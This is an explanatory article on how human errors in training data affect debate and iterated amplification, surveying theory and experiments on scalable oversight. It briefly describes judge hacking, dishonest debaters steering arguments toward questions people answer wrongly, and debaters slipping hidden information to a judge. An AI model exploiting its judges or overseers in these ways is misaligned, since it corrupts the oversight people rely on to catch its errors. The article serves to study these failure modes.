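# How well debate and amplification withstand errors in their training data

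## Debate, amplification and the human data they are trained on

Debate and amplification are scalable oversight methods for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both in 2018. In debate, AI systems argue about an answer, and their reward depends on the verdict of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by combining a model's answers to easier ones, and developers then train the model on the combined answer.

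Debate and amplification both still rely on human data. People choose the questions, answer some of them, supply the examples an AI judge learns from, and state what they value. They make mistakes in all of these tasks, and how far a mistake spreads depends on the task in which it was made.

### Why a capable model is hard to supervise

Developers train a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A program can do the scoring in a game like Go, but for most useful work people do it, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the main model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

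Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by what a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. A person cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they go well. In a third group, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for a person to see. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call such tasks "beyond human scale" and give economic policy as an example. An overseer could judge a policy by waiting to see how the economy grows, but a model learns very slowly from feedback that takes years to arrive.

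Computer code is a more everyday case. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes judges who cannot tell how a model's code will run by reading it. In mathematics, OpenAI published 722 AI-written papers in October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who found one of the papers unintelligible, although it solved one of his favourite problems. Mathematicians can use proof-checking software, but no program can check whether advice about a medicine is safe.

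An overseer who misses some flaws does more harm in training than in ordinary review. Training a model on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they overlook, so the remaining errors are concentrated among the kinds reviewers are worst at catching. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI-written safety research, but it applies wherever approval is the reward. In the extreme case, called judge hacking, a model wins the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of being right.

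### One round of debate training

In the 2018 version of the game, which is zero-sum, two debaters receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater proposes Alaska for a holiday and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of objections to a point the judge can settle, rather than listing everything that bears on the choice. If both are good at predicting which objections would succeed, that line is evidence about all the lines they left out.

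More recent work often gives the two sides different jobs. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran such a game at Google DeepMind, and a round of it goes like this:

1. The training program draws a question from a set of competition mathematics problems.
2. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
3. The critic reads the question and the solution and writes a critique, with a limit of 150 words or fewer.
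4. The judge, a smaller model that the experimenters leave unchanged throughout, reads all of this and votes on whether the final answer is correct. It votes eight times, independently.
5. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the remainder. Six votes out of eight give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

A reinforcement-learning algorithm then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that better-rewarded outputs become more likely. One model plays both roles under different instructions, so training on either role changes the same weights. The model learns only from the judge's verdict. The experimenters know the correct answers (the ground truth), but in the debate runs they use them only to measure how training went. The judge's weakness is also deliberate, because Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use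 each generation of models to judge the training of the next.

Many experiments have staged debates to settle individual questions, but the concern here is with debate as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that accompanies the paper of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that at deployment they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic, the rebuttals and the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise treats debate as a way to produce reward labels. A wrong verdict in a one-off debate spoils only that answer, whereas one in training changes the model's weights and so can affect answers to questions that nobody debated, given to users who have no critic to consult.

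Experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and nobody argues back, to find out whether the opponent contributes anything. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) makes this comparison, using consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback.

### One round of iterated amplification

Amplification breaks a question into smaller ones and, unlike debate, has no opponent. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A planner who judged the designs at a glance would probably choose badly, so the planner asks which design is more useful, what each costs and what could go wrong. A copy of the model answers each of these smaller questions, and the planner combines the answers into a verdict. Each smaller question can be broken up further.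 For instance, the question of cost can be split into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city.

Christiano and colleagues write H for the human expert, X for the model, and Amplify^H(X) for the expert working with several copies of the model. Four processes run side by side:

1. The program draws a question Q. The expert poses a subquestion, the model answers it, and this repeats a fixed number of times before the expert gives a final answer A. The program records every step.
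2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate the expert, both in posing subquestions and in combining the answers.
3. H′ then stands in for the expert and, with copies of X, answers many more questions.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of question and answer, and learns to give in one step what the whole team produced in several.

At first X answers at random, so the expert can only answer well the questions they could answer alone. X learns to copy these answers. The expert can then use X's answers to simple questions to handle slightly harder ones, X learns those too, and the process repeats. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a very large team of copies of the expert. The subquestions help train X, but the finished model need not use them.

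The 2018 experiments tested this on five computational puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network. Amplification learned them with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on the correct answers. It called on an expert between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the "expert" was a hand-written program that broke up the puzzles without mistakes, so the results don't show how a fallible person's mistakes would affect training. When a few thousand human decisions generate millions of training answers, an error in those decisions can affect many of the answers.

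### Where human data enter

In amplification, developers must choose training questions that cover both the questions of real interest and every subquestion that arises in answering them. Christiano and colleagues make this the system designer's responsibility. Debate has a related difficulty. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on AISI's debate research, explains that the questions trained debaters put to a person at the end of an argument may differ greatly from those people normally receive. If they do, people's good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how well they will answer the questions that decide debates.

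People also give answers. In debate, they give a verdict on either the whole transcript or the last small claim the argument has narrowed to. In amplification, they decide what to ask and how to combine the answers, and they answer the simplest questions directly. The model first learns to copy those simple answers, and everything it learns later builds on them.

People judge slowly, however, so a model soon takes over from them. Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. They expected it to need less data than the debaters because they assumed that judging is easier than debating. In amplification, H′ has the same function. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add a practical reason for using a model: one attempt at a task can now run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which no person could judge quickly.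 Errors can therefore also enter through the examples used to train the AI judge. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) ask for separate evidence on how far the human judgments depart from reality and how far the simulated judge departs from the humans. Either error can occur without the other, because an AI judge can perfectly imitate a person who was mistaken or misrepresent one who was right.

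Value data are human judgments, ratings or written principles that tell a model what people want or think right. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes the basic method, which is to ask people many questions about what they want, train a model of their values on the replies, and optimise the AI system against that model. The replies may be poor because people favour their own group, lack specialist knowledge, or cannot think a long question through. Value judgments are also mixed with factual ones. The transit planner who combines cost and risk into one verdict has to decide which risks are acceptable, and Christiano and colleagues want the model to learn such decisions along with everything else. Buhl and colleagues instead restrict their argument to questions about AI research and exclude value judgments, partly because they expect people to be less biased on research questions.

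### Four kinds of error

Theorists often model the person as a human oracle, which returns an answer, possibly wrong, to each question. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* defines the oracle as a function from each question to a probability distribution over answers. This makes it possible to distinguish clearly between two kinds of mistake.

A random error varies each time a person is asked the same question, so asking repeatedly averages it out. If a person answers a question correctly 80 percent of the time, independently each time, the majority of eleven answers is right about 99 percent of the time. Repetition doesn't correct a systematic error, because the error recurs whenever the same question is asked. If the person is wrong 80 percent of the time, the majority of eleven answers is wrong about 99 percent of the time, and asking more often makes a wrong majority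 even more likely. The way to correct a systematic error is to ask different questions whose answers expose it.

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over the course of training and worry only about systematic ones. That is reasonable where people give a fresh answer each time, or where many similar examples outweigh an error. But an error saved in a file is the same each time the file is read, so repeated readings don't average it out.

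A selection error is a fault in how examples are chosen, such as leaving out a kind of case. A shared error is a mistake that debaters, critics or judges all make, so none of them exposes it.

A developer might collect 1,000 question-and-answer pairs on drug safety, with fifty wrong answers and no questions about children. The wrong answers are random errors if they come from slips, such as a tired pharmacist misreading a table they would read correctly the next morning. They are systematic errors if the pharmacists all relied on the same outdated list of drug interactions, because they would give the same answers again. The error rate is 5 percent either way, so the developer cannot tell from the rate alone which kind of error the data contains. The lack of questions about children is a selection error. Even if every answer about adults were right, a model trained on them would still have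 to guess at a dose for a six-year-old. Testing the model on pairs held back from the same file would not reveal this gap, because those pairs also leave out children.

Any of these faults can become a shared error. If the developer trains the proposer, the critic and the judge on the same 1,000 pairs, all three may learn that a dangerous combination of drugs is harmless. The proposer would then recommend the combination, the critic would find nothing to attack, and the judge would approve. Debate training is exposed to this by design because both debaters usually share one set of weights, an arrangement Irving and colleagues favour because it keeps the opponents equally strong. Bowkis and colleagues list shared weights, shared data and shared human biases among the reasons why errors in different pieces of AI research may be correlated.

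### The hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie

Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and training debaters to win pushes them towards it. Amplification depends on a similar assumption, that a person asking subquestions can catch a false answer more easily than the model can sustain it.

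Irving and colleagues call the claim empirical and say it has to be tested in each setting. Complexity theory has a formal counterpart, but it assumes a judge who makes no errors. They compare debate to Go, where a novice can tell which of two masters won because the rules fix the score. An argument about medicines has no such rules, so the judge has to rely on their own beliefs and reasoning.

In Irving and colleagues' one experiment with trained judges, debate made the verdicts far more accurate, but the remaining errors were concentrated on particular digits. They trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels, and it was correct 59.4 percent of the time. Then two players who could see the whole image each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing three pixels each to the classifier. The honest player won on 88.9 percent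 of the images. The classifier's mistakes on random pixels had been scattered across the digits, but the liar's wins clustered on 8 and 9, because it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the rules let players reveal only the bright pixels of a digit, so an honest player could not point to the dark gap that rules out an 8.

Human judges also have weaknesses, and capable models are good at persuasion. In the 18,978 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems persuaded people more reliably than human experts, including world championship debaters, did. Both sides in a debate have that skill, so the outcome depends on whether arguing for the truth is still an advantage with the particular judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier that would help judges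 above some threshold of ability and magnify the faults of those below it, though it offers the threshold only as an intuition. A judge trained on the drug-safety pairs could be above or below that threshold, depending on the question. When a question involves one of the fifty wrong answers in those pairs, a critic may raise a correct objection and still lose the debate.

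## What the theory guarantees when human answers are wrong

The theory of debate starts from a procedure, M, that combines a person's answers to many questions by fixed rules and returns a verdict. The human oracle H stands for the person, and M(H) is the verdict based on that person's answers. For a long legal contract, a lawyer might judge whether each of 10,000 clauses is sound, and M would return "approve" only if the lawyer says yes every time. No developer could pay for that on every training example, so debate is designed to reach M(H) while people answer only a few of the questions.

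Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal and later became AISI's chief scientist, divides the case for this scheme's safety into two claims. The first is that M(H) is safe and stays safe under the small deviations that imperfect training leaves behind. The second is that training by debate reproduces M(H), apart from such deviations. Systematic human bias can make the first claim false no matter how well the debate goes. If the lawyer always misreads a certain kind of liability clause, both a full run of M and a flawless debate approve a bad contract.

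Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes what a safe M(H) would require. M has access to the truth only through people's answers, so M itself must include the repeated and alternative questions that correct people's errors. If pharmacists rely on an outdated list of drug interactions, M could instead include questions about whether one medicine blocks the enzyme that clears another, and what happens to patients when the second builds up. The pharmacists may answer both questions correctly, and together the answers reveal the danger. Irving considers this a demanding requirement for M, and most theorems about debate assume that it has been met.

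### What doubly-efficient debate proves

The 2018 theory gave both debaters unlimited computing power. That left open the possibility that an honest debater could win only by searching through every possible answer, which no real model can do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side does little more work than solving the problem takes, and the judge does far less. The honest side still has the better chance of winning when its opponent has unlimited computing power. The simplest version has three steps:

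1. The proposer writes out every step of M, including the answer it predicts a person would give to each question.
2. The critic points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else, asking a person if the step is a human answer. If the step is right, the proposer wins. If it is wrong, the critic wins.

If the proposer's verdict is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest critic can find that step by running M. The critic has no error to identify if every step is right. If M takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T log T, while the number of human answers does not depend on T.

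The competition between debaters is essential here. Some famous results in complexity theory let a single untrusted prover convince a much weaker checker, but they fail when the computation consults a black box, a source such as a person that returns answers without showing how it reached them.

People also disagree with one another, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a version in which H answers at random, as if the judge picked a new person each time. The proposer states the probability that a person would say yes, and the critic may stop the debate to challenge that number. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer leaves out one study and says there is a three-quarters probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. The critic challenges this, and the judge shows the study to a group of raters. The proposer wins if the share who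 find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

That verdict doesn't depend on whether the study really has a flaw. If three quarters of raters see a flaw that isn't there, "three quarters" is still the winning report, and a proposer that reported the truth about the study would lose. The theorem defines the correct answer as whatever M outputs when it uses people's answers, so it holds whether or not those people are well informed. It supports the claim that debate can reproduce M(H), but gives no evidence about whether M(H) is safe.

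The random version also needs M to be insensitive to small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require a number K such that, if the probability of a yes shifts by at most δ on every question, M's probability of outputting yes shifts by less than K times δ. An average over a population meets this condition with a small K, but a procedure that checks whether the number of yes answers is odd does not, because one changed answer flips the result. The condition limits the effect of slight errors on many questions, but not the effect of a gross error on one question, because δ is then close to 1 and the bound allows M's verdict to change completely.

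The number of human answers grows with the square of K and is "constant" only in that it doesn't grow with the length of the task. With K equal to 1 and the constants printed in the protocol, the judge must detect a discrepancy of one part in 600, and settling a single challenge takes about 20 million human answers. This figure doesn't predict how many answers would be needed in practice, because theorists choose such constants to make a proof easy, and the version checked in the proof language Lean uses different ones. But it does show that a developer can't work out from the theorem alone how many people to hire.

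All those answers must also be independent, even when the judge repeats a question. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, keep this assumption but identify a way it might fail. The protocol tolerates small inaccuracies, so a debater can pass extra information to the judge by slightly shifting the probabilities it reports, and still win with a correct verdict. The amount of extra information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They warn that the way a debater presents evidence may influence the judge's later judgments, in which case debates would change answers that the theory treats as fixed.

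Training may also fail to find a winning honest strategy even when one exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on training succeeding, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory of scalable oversight should centre on what models can learn. The conclusion of the 2024 paper describes human judgement as fallible in many ways and leaves open whether debate could still work if H gave wrong answers on some limited set of questions.

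### Whether fewer answers make each one costlier

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure how little a judge needs to read, counted in bits (single yes-or-no items) from the debate and the original input. They represent the computation as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic gives the address of one gate it says is wrong. The judge reads the address, that gate's output and its two inputs.

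An address in a circuit of s gates takes log₂(s) bits, so the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits. That is about 23 bits for a million gates and about 43 for a trillion. The main theorem is that the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length for exactly the problems that debate can settle efficiently. These are roughly the problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. The paper gives a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input. Letting the judge use random choices barely reduces the number. A judge who may err a third of the time must still read about 17 bits for a function that depends on every bit of a million-bit input.

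The theorem assumes that the judge reads each bit correctly and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The paper lists questions that call on human values as an open problem. The scheme has no tolerance for reading errors. If a judge had a 1 percent chance of misreading each of 23 bits, the chance of at least one error would be about 21 percent, and an error in the address would send the judge to a different gate, probably a sound one. A computer could look up the address reliably, but the step found there may still need a human answer, and the whole debate would then depend on that answer.

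This dependence on a few answers is an advantage when errors are random. Suppose a person answers a question correctly 70 percent of the time, independently each time it is asked. If the person is asked 25 times, the majority answer is wrong about 1.75 percent of the time. If M asks 1,000 such questions 25 times each, a full run takes 25,000 answers and still produces 17 or 18 wrong majorities on average. A debate that narrows to one question needs only 25 answers and has about a 1.75 percent chance of going wrong. The developer can also ask that one question more times, and asking it 145 times brings the chance of error below one in 100,000.

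If the person is right only 30 percent of the time, the majority of 25 answers is wrong about 98 percent of the time. Whether an error is random or systematic can depend on whom the developer asks. If 30 percent of pharmacists believe a false rule, asking one of the believers 25 times produces 25 wrong answers, but the majority of 25 pharmacists chosen at random is wrong only about 1.75 percent of the time. Asking a different person each time therefore turns a minority's misconception into random error, but it can't help when most of the profession shares the misconception.

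Systematic errors can do more damage in a debate than in a full run because the debaters have to predict people's answers. Suppose M asks 1,000 questions about a contract and approves it if at least 900 answers are favourable. Of those answers, 950 would be favourable, but people are wrong about one of the 950. In a full run, that mistake does not change the outcome. In a debate, the proposer has to write down all 1,000 answers in advance. If it writes the true answer to the question that people get wrong, the critic points to that question, the person's answer contradicts the record, and the proposer loses. The proposer would have won if it had predicted the mistake and recorded the wrong answer.

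The theorems exclude this case by assuming that debaters predict people accurately on every question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede in the 2024 paper that this may overestimate AI systems, and ask whether approximate predictions could be enough. Each human error that the proposer fails to predict can lose it a debate, so training rewards it for learning people's mistakes along with their knowledge.

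### Letting the critic overwrite some answers

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a way to make debate tolerate some of those mistakes. It begins with a procedure N that would be safe if people made no errors, or perhaps only random ones. Irving then assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which questions those are. The share refers to a probability distribution over questions, written μ, under which some questions may be more likely than others. Errors whose location people do know can "hopefully be dealt with by other means". The debate then runs like this:

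1. The proposer defends a statement and the critic tries to refute it.
2. The critic chooses a rule that marks certain questions. Under μ, the marked questions may make up at most a share ε of the total.
3. Whenever the debate calls for a human answer to an unmarked question, the person's answer stands. If the critic has marked the question, it may replace the answer with any other.
4. The judge reaches a verdict using the answers that result.

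Suppose the statement is false and the proposer would win only because of human errors. An honest critic can mark exactly the questions people get wrong, since these make up at most an ε share, and replace the wrong answers with right ones. N then behaves as if people were infallible, and the proposer loses. But when the statement is true, a dishonest critic can use the same power to replace right answers with wrong ones. Irving concludes that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win exactly when it has an argument that survives errors on any ε share of questions. The post gives no detailed proof, though the reasoning is short.

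If the assumption about ε holds, false statements lose, but so do true statements whose only support is fragile. So when the proposer loses, that doesn't show that its statement is false. A developer could hold a second debate on the opposite statement, and treat the matter as unresolved if the proposer loses both times. Guarding against false statements in this way means the system answers fewer questions.

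A small example shows how much support a statement needs. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 2 percent, so the critic can overwrite 20 answers. If an argument that a medicine is safe depends on five answers all being right, the critic can defeat it by overwriting one of them, even if people answered all five correctly. Now suppose the proposer has 21 lines of support, each sufficient on its own, with no question in common. The critic must break every line to win, and breaking each one takes at least one overwrite. After 20 overwrites at least one line still stands, so the proposer wins.

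With only 20 lines it would lose. It would also lose with 21 lines if they all depended on the same laboratory's measurements and one question settled whether those measurements were sound, because the critic would overwrite that answer and defeat all 21 lines. A statement can also survive without separate lines if it needs only a majority of studies to support it. Suppose it holds whenever most of 99 studies support it. If 70 do, then 20 overwrites leave 50, which is still a majority. If 69 do, the critic can reduce them to 49 and win.

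This standard is hard to meet for the kinds of reasoning people most want to check. A mathematical proof is usually a single long chain of steps, and so is much of the reasoning behind a computer program. The standard suits evidence that accumulates from many sources, as in medicine or history, provided the sources are really independent.

Real debaters have limited computing power, so a critic can mark only a set of questions that it can describe compactly. It could mark every question whose answer comes from an outdated list of drug interactions, but perhaps not questions affected by a large number of unrelated misconceptions. Irving expects, though not confidently, that a meaningful guarantee still holds under this limit.

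### Ordinary questions and the questions that decide debates

The guarantee depends on μ, the probability distribution over questions, and Irving calls the protocol misleading until someone specifies μ. The two candidates are the natural distribution of questions people receive and the distribution of questions that trained debaters actually ask a person to judge.

Debate training can turn a low human error rate into a high one. If people are wrong on 20 of 1,000 equally common questions, their natural error rate is 2 percent. But training rewards a proposer with a false statement for steering the argument towards one of those 20. If 60 percent of debates came to end on one of them, people would give wrong answers in 60 percent of debates, even though they were no less accurate on any given question.

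Measuring the critic's allowance against the natural distribution deals with this steering. The 20 bad questions still count as only 2 percent, so an honest critic can mark them all, however often debates lead there. But marking a rare question then uses very little of the allowance. If each specialised question makes up one millionth of what people normally hear, the critic can mark 20,000 of them within the 2 percent allowance. A true argument about an obscure enzyme, built entirely from specialised questions, would almost certainly lose.

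With the induced distribution, the critic can mark only 2 percent of the questions that debates reach, so a specialised argument is more likely to survive. But this requires the much stronger assumption that people would correctly answer at least 98 percent of the strange questions that skilled debaters choose. Irving notes that developers can always observe the induced distribution by watching trained debaters, while they may not know the natural one. With either distribution, the theory still assumes that people err on at most a share ε of the questions.

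The critic's marking rule raises a practical problem too. It has to cover every question that could possibly arise, which makes it far too large to write down. Irving suggests using a saved copy of the critic in its place:

1. The debaters receive the question under debate.
2. The system saves a copy of the critic as it is at that moment. Irving names the copy Cliff.
3. To find out whether the critic has marked some question, the system asks Cliff, and then resets Cliff to its saved state.
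4. The system draws sample questions from μ and checks that Cliff rejects no more than a share ε of them.
5. The debate proceeds, and the critic may set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

Cliff starts from the same state each time, so it cannot change its decision on a question to suit the argument. The proposer and the critic both continue from the saved state, so they can predict what Cliff will do. The sampling in step 4 only counts Cliff's rejections, so it needs no human answers, but it does need questions drawn from μ.

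But Cliff must decide what to reject before the argument begins, so it would have to work out which human answers might matter and which are likely to be wrong. Irving considers building up Cliff's decisions gradually as the debate narrows, but doesn't know how to do it. Different branches of an argument can depend on the same question, so there is no simple way to divide the allowance among them.

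### How to set ε, and whether robust arguments exist

In a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no ground truth to compare people's answers with.

Irving replied that answers that take more effort are, in some cases, more accurate, so a developer could give a sample of questions to a team of experts with plenty of time and see how often the ordinary answers differ. This requires knowing μ, which Irving admits is hard. It also measures only the errors that extra effort removes. If the experts learned the same false rule as everyone else, their answers will match the ordinary ones and the developer will underestimate ε.

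The other reply was to choose ε by what keeps the system useful. The developer raises ε until the system stops making progress on some task, such as AI safety research, then lowers it slightly. Irving says this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error allowance the task can tolerate, which is worth knowing, but gives no evidence that people's actual error rate is lower. If people are wrong on 5 percent of questions and the system stops working at 3 percent, the developer will choose an ε just under 3 percent, which is too low to cover people's errors.

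Wei Dai's deeper worry was that important questions might rarely have arguments that survive an ε share of errors. Dai drew an analogy to the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop, which no program can solve for all programs. Suppose H answers such questions perfectly, μ gives every program equal probability, and the debate concerns one particular program. The answers that bear on that program are a tiny fraction of the total, so the critic can overwrite all of them without exceeding ε. The proposer then wins only if it can prove its case without H.

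Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy is, and Irving's reply addressed only the choice of ε. The analogy is stronger when the relevant questions are rare. Doctors ask many everyday questions whose answers depend on whether a widely used painkiller raises blood pressure, and a critic would use up its allowance before it could overwrite all those answers. For a question at the edge of research, however, nearly all the relevant evidence is rare. Developers most need scalable oversight for such questions, so the analogy is a serious objection even though real questions are not as isolated as arbitrary programs.

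Dai also asked whether the critic chooses its rule after seeing the question under debate. In the version with Cliff it does, because the system saves the copy only after the question arrives. The guarantee against false statements doesn't require this order, since people's mistakes don't depend on the question and a critic with unlimited knowledge could mark them all beforehand. Choosing the rule beforehand would also make it harder for a dishonest critic to target a particular true argument. But a real critic would have to know every mistake people make before the first debate, which is more than the protocol requires of Cliff.

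Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected to how the theory models human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or flattered, and manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. A single error rate, ε, doesn't distinguish among these cases. The formal model could treat each wording of a question as a separate question, so that a flattering version has its own error rate. That would greatly enlarge the set of questions, and the most effective manipulative wordings would probably be rare in ordinary life. The critic could then mark them with little penalty, but only if it recognised them.

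### Later work on arguments that survive errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) introduced a debate protocol for long chains of subclaims. It appeared a month after Irving's post and still listed systematic errors in human input as an open problem. Two papers from 2026 develop the idea that an argument should hold even if some answers are wrong, but neither uses the critic's overwriting rule or the saved copy.

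*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the critic. The paper calls a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the answers it receives does not change its output. For such computations, one untrusted AI system can convince a checker of the output while the checker asks people only a few questions. In the cryptographic version, the AI system first commits to a full list of questions and answers, which it cannot alter later. It then proves that the computation accepts when given those answers. Finally, the checker picks 2/ε entries at random and asks people those questions.

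When ε is 2 percent, the checker asks 100 questions. It chooses them at random, so nobody can steer it towards questions that people get wrong. If more than 2 percent of the listed answers differ from what people say, the chance that all 100 checks miss the difference is at most about 13 percent. With 300 checks, the chance is at most about 0.2 percent. If 2 percent or fewer of the answers differ, robustness ensures that the differences don't affect the output.

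Chen and colleagues still treat H's answers as the standard, but the same margin can also cover human mistakes. Suppose the computation's questions are set in advance and its output stays the same when up to 4 percent of the answers change. If people are wrong on 2 percent of the questions and the AI system misreports another 2 percent, the output is still right. This ε is also easier to interpret than Irving's, because it refers to the questions in one known computation and doesn't require estimating what people normally hear.

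Chen and colleagues' method requires someone to write the computation down beforehand, and they leave open the case of tasks that people do not know how to perform. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) that no single-prover method of this kind works for all computations that query a black box. When the output depends on every answer being right, as in the contract procedure that rejects if even one clause is unsound, the checker has to check every answer.

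Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rewording each question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works for random errors and for errors caused by a particular wording, but usually not for a misconception that most people share.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, keep the critic and let it win if the proposer's argument is too fragile. Suppose a claim is true when most of 99 papers support it. If the proposer says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be misreported, so a critic who checks one at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a misreported paper. If the proposer says that exactly 50 do, a single misreported paper would overturn the claim, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. Under these rules, the critic can win by pointing this out, without checking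 any papers.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by a number ρ, which is 4 in the case of 66 papers. When an argument breaks into subclaims over d levels, each debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ equal to 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 debates are enough to expose a false claim with 99 percent probability. Checking every claim at the bottom of a three-level tree in which each claim splits into 99 subclaims would take 970,299 human answers. They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses people only as a source of answers.

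The proof assumes that the person's final answer is correct, and its calculations would not hold if people made mistakes. Suppose people wrongly reject 2 percent of sound claims at the bottom of the argument. An honest proposer would then lose about six of the 300 debates through human error, while a lie detected at the minimum rate would cause only about five losses. A single lost debate would no longer prove that the proposer had lied. A developer would have to compare loss rates over many more debates and know how often people err on exactly the questions those debates reach.

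Neither paper reports an experiment. Chen and colleagues say it is still unknown which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for their method.

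## How one wrong answer spreads through a chain of subquestions

The damage done by a wrong answer at the bottom of the chain depends on the rule that combines the parts. A lawyer who approves a contract only if every clause is sound has to be right about every clause. Amplification often combines the answers to subquestions in the same way, into a claim that is true only if every part is true. So does recursive debate, in which one debater splits a claim into subclaims and the debate moves into one of them, repeating until it reaches a claim that a person can judge.

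Suppose that establishing a true claim requires a "yes" to each of 100 subquestions. Each answer has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and the errors are fixed, so asking again brings the same wrong answer. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so a procedure that checks every part rejects this true claim 63 percent of the time. Debate does no better, because a critic who may choose which part to contest needs just one wrong answer. The critic is supposed to find weak points in a lying proposer's case, but here finds the mistakes of the people who answer the subquestions.

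If the verdict depends on an average, one error matters little. With 100 studies that each count for or against a treatment, one misread study moves the average by one percentage point. At a 1 percent error rate, the chance that people misread ten or more of the 100 is below one in a million, so errors are very unlikely to overturn a clear majority.

The longer the chain, the more accurate each answer must be. If a claim has 100 necessary parts, the error rate on each part must be about 0.1 percent for all of them to be answered correctly 90 percent of the time. With 1,000 parts, it must be about 0.01 percent.

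### How errors build up in amplification

The 2018 amplification experiments show this build-up on a small scale. In one puzzle, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the task is to find where an item ends up after many steps. A hand-written program stood in for the human expert and split each problem in half. For a 32-step question, it queried the model for the item's position after 16 steps, then for the position 16 steps after that. If the first answer is wrong, the second question starts from the wrong place, and the final answer is wrong unless another mistake happens to cancel the first. If the model errs on 1 percent of 16-step questions, the program and model together therefore err on about 2 percent of 32-step questions.

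Christiano and colleagues measured accuracy separately at each depth and found that each level lost a little accuracy in two ways. The team was slightly less accurate on questions at one depth than the model was on questions one level shallower, because the team needed several correct answers at once. The model was also less accurate than the team it was learning to imitate. Both losses were small enough for the model to learn all five puzzles.

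The conditions were favourable, though. When the program asked for a basic fact, such as where one step of the rule leads, it always received the correct answer. When the model's subanswers contradicted each other, the program could return a question mark instead of guessing. And the puzzles grew harder only once the model matched at least 85 percent of the team's answers. That threshold measured agreement with the team rather than accuracy, so a consistent mistake by the team would not have held training back. The experiments are evidence that a model's own errors need not keep spreading when the basic facts are all correct.

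Errors may also grow simply because each model learns from the output of the last. Beth Barnes, who has run debate experiments with human participants, told the AI risk research podcast AXRP (2021) that each repetition of this process adds a level to the tree of subquestions that the model imitates.

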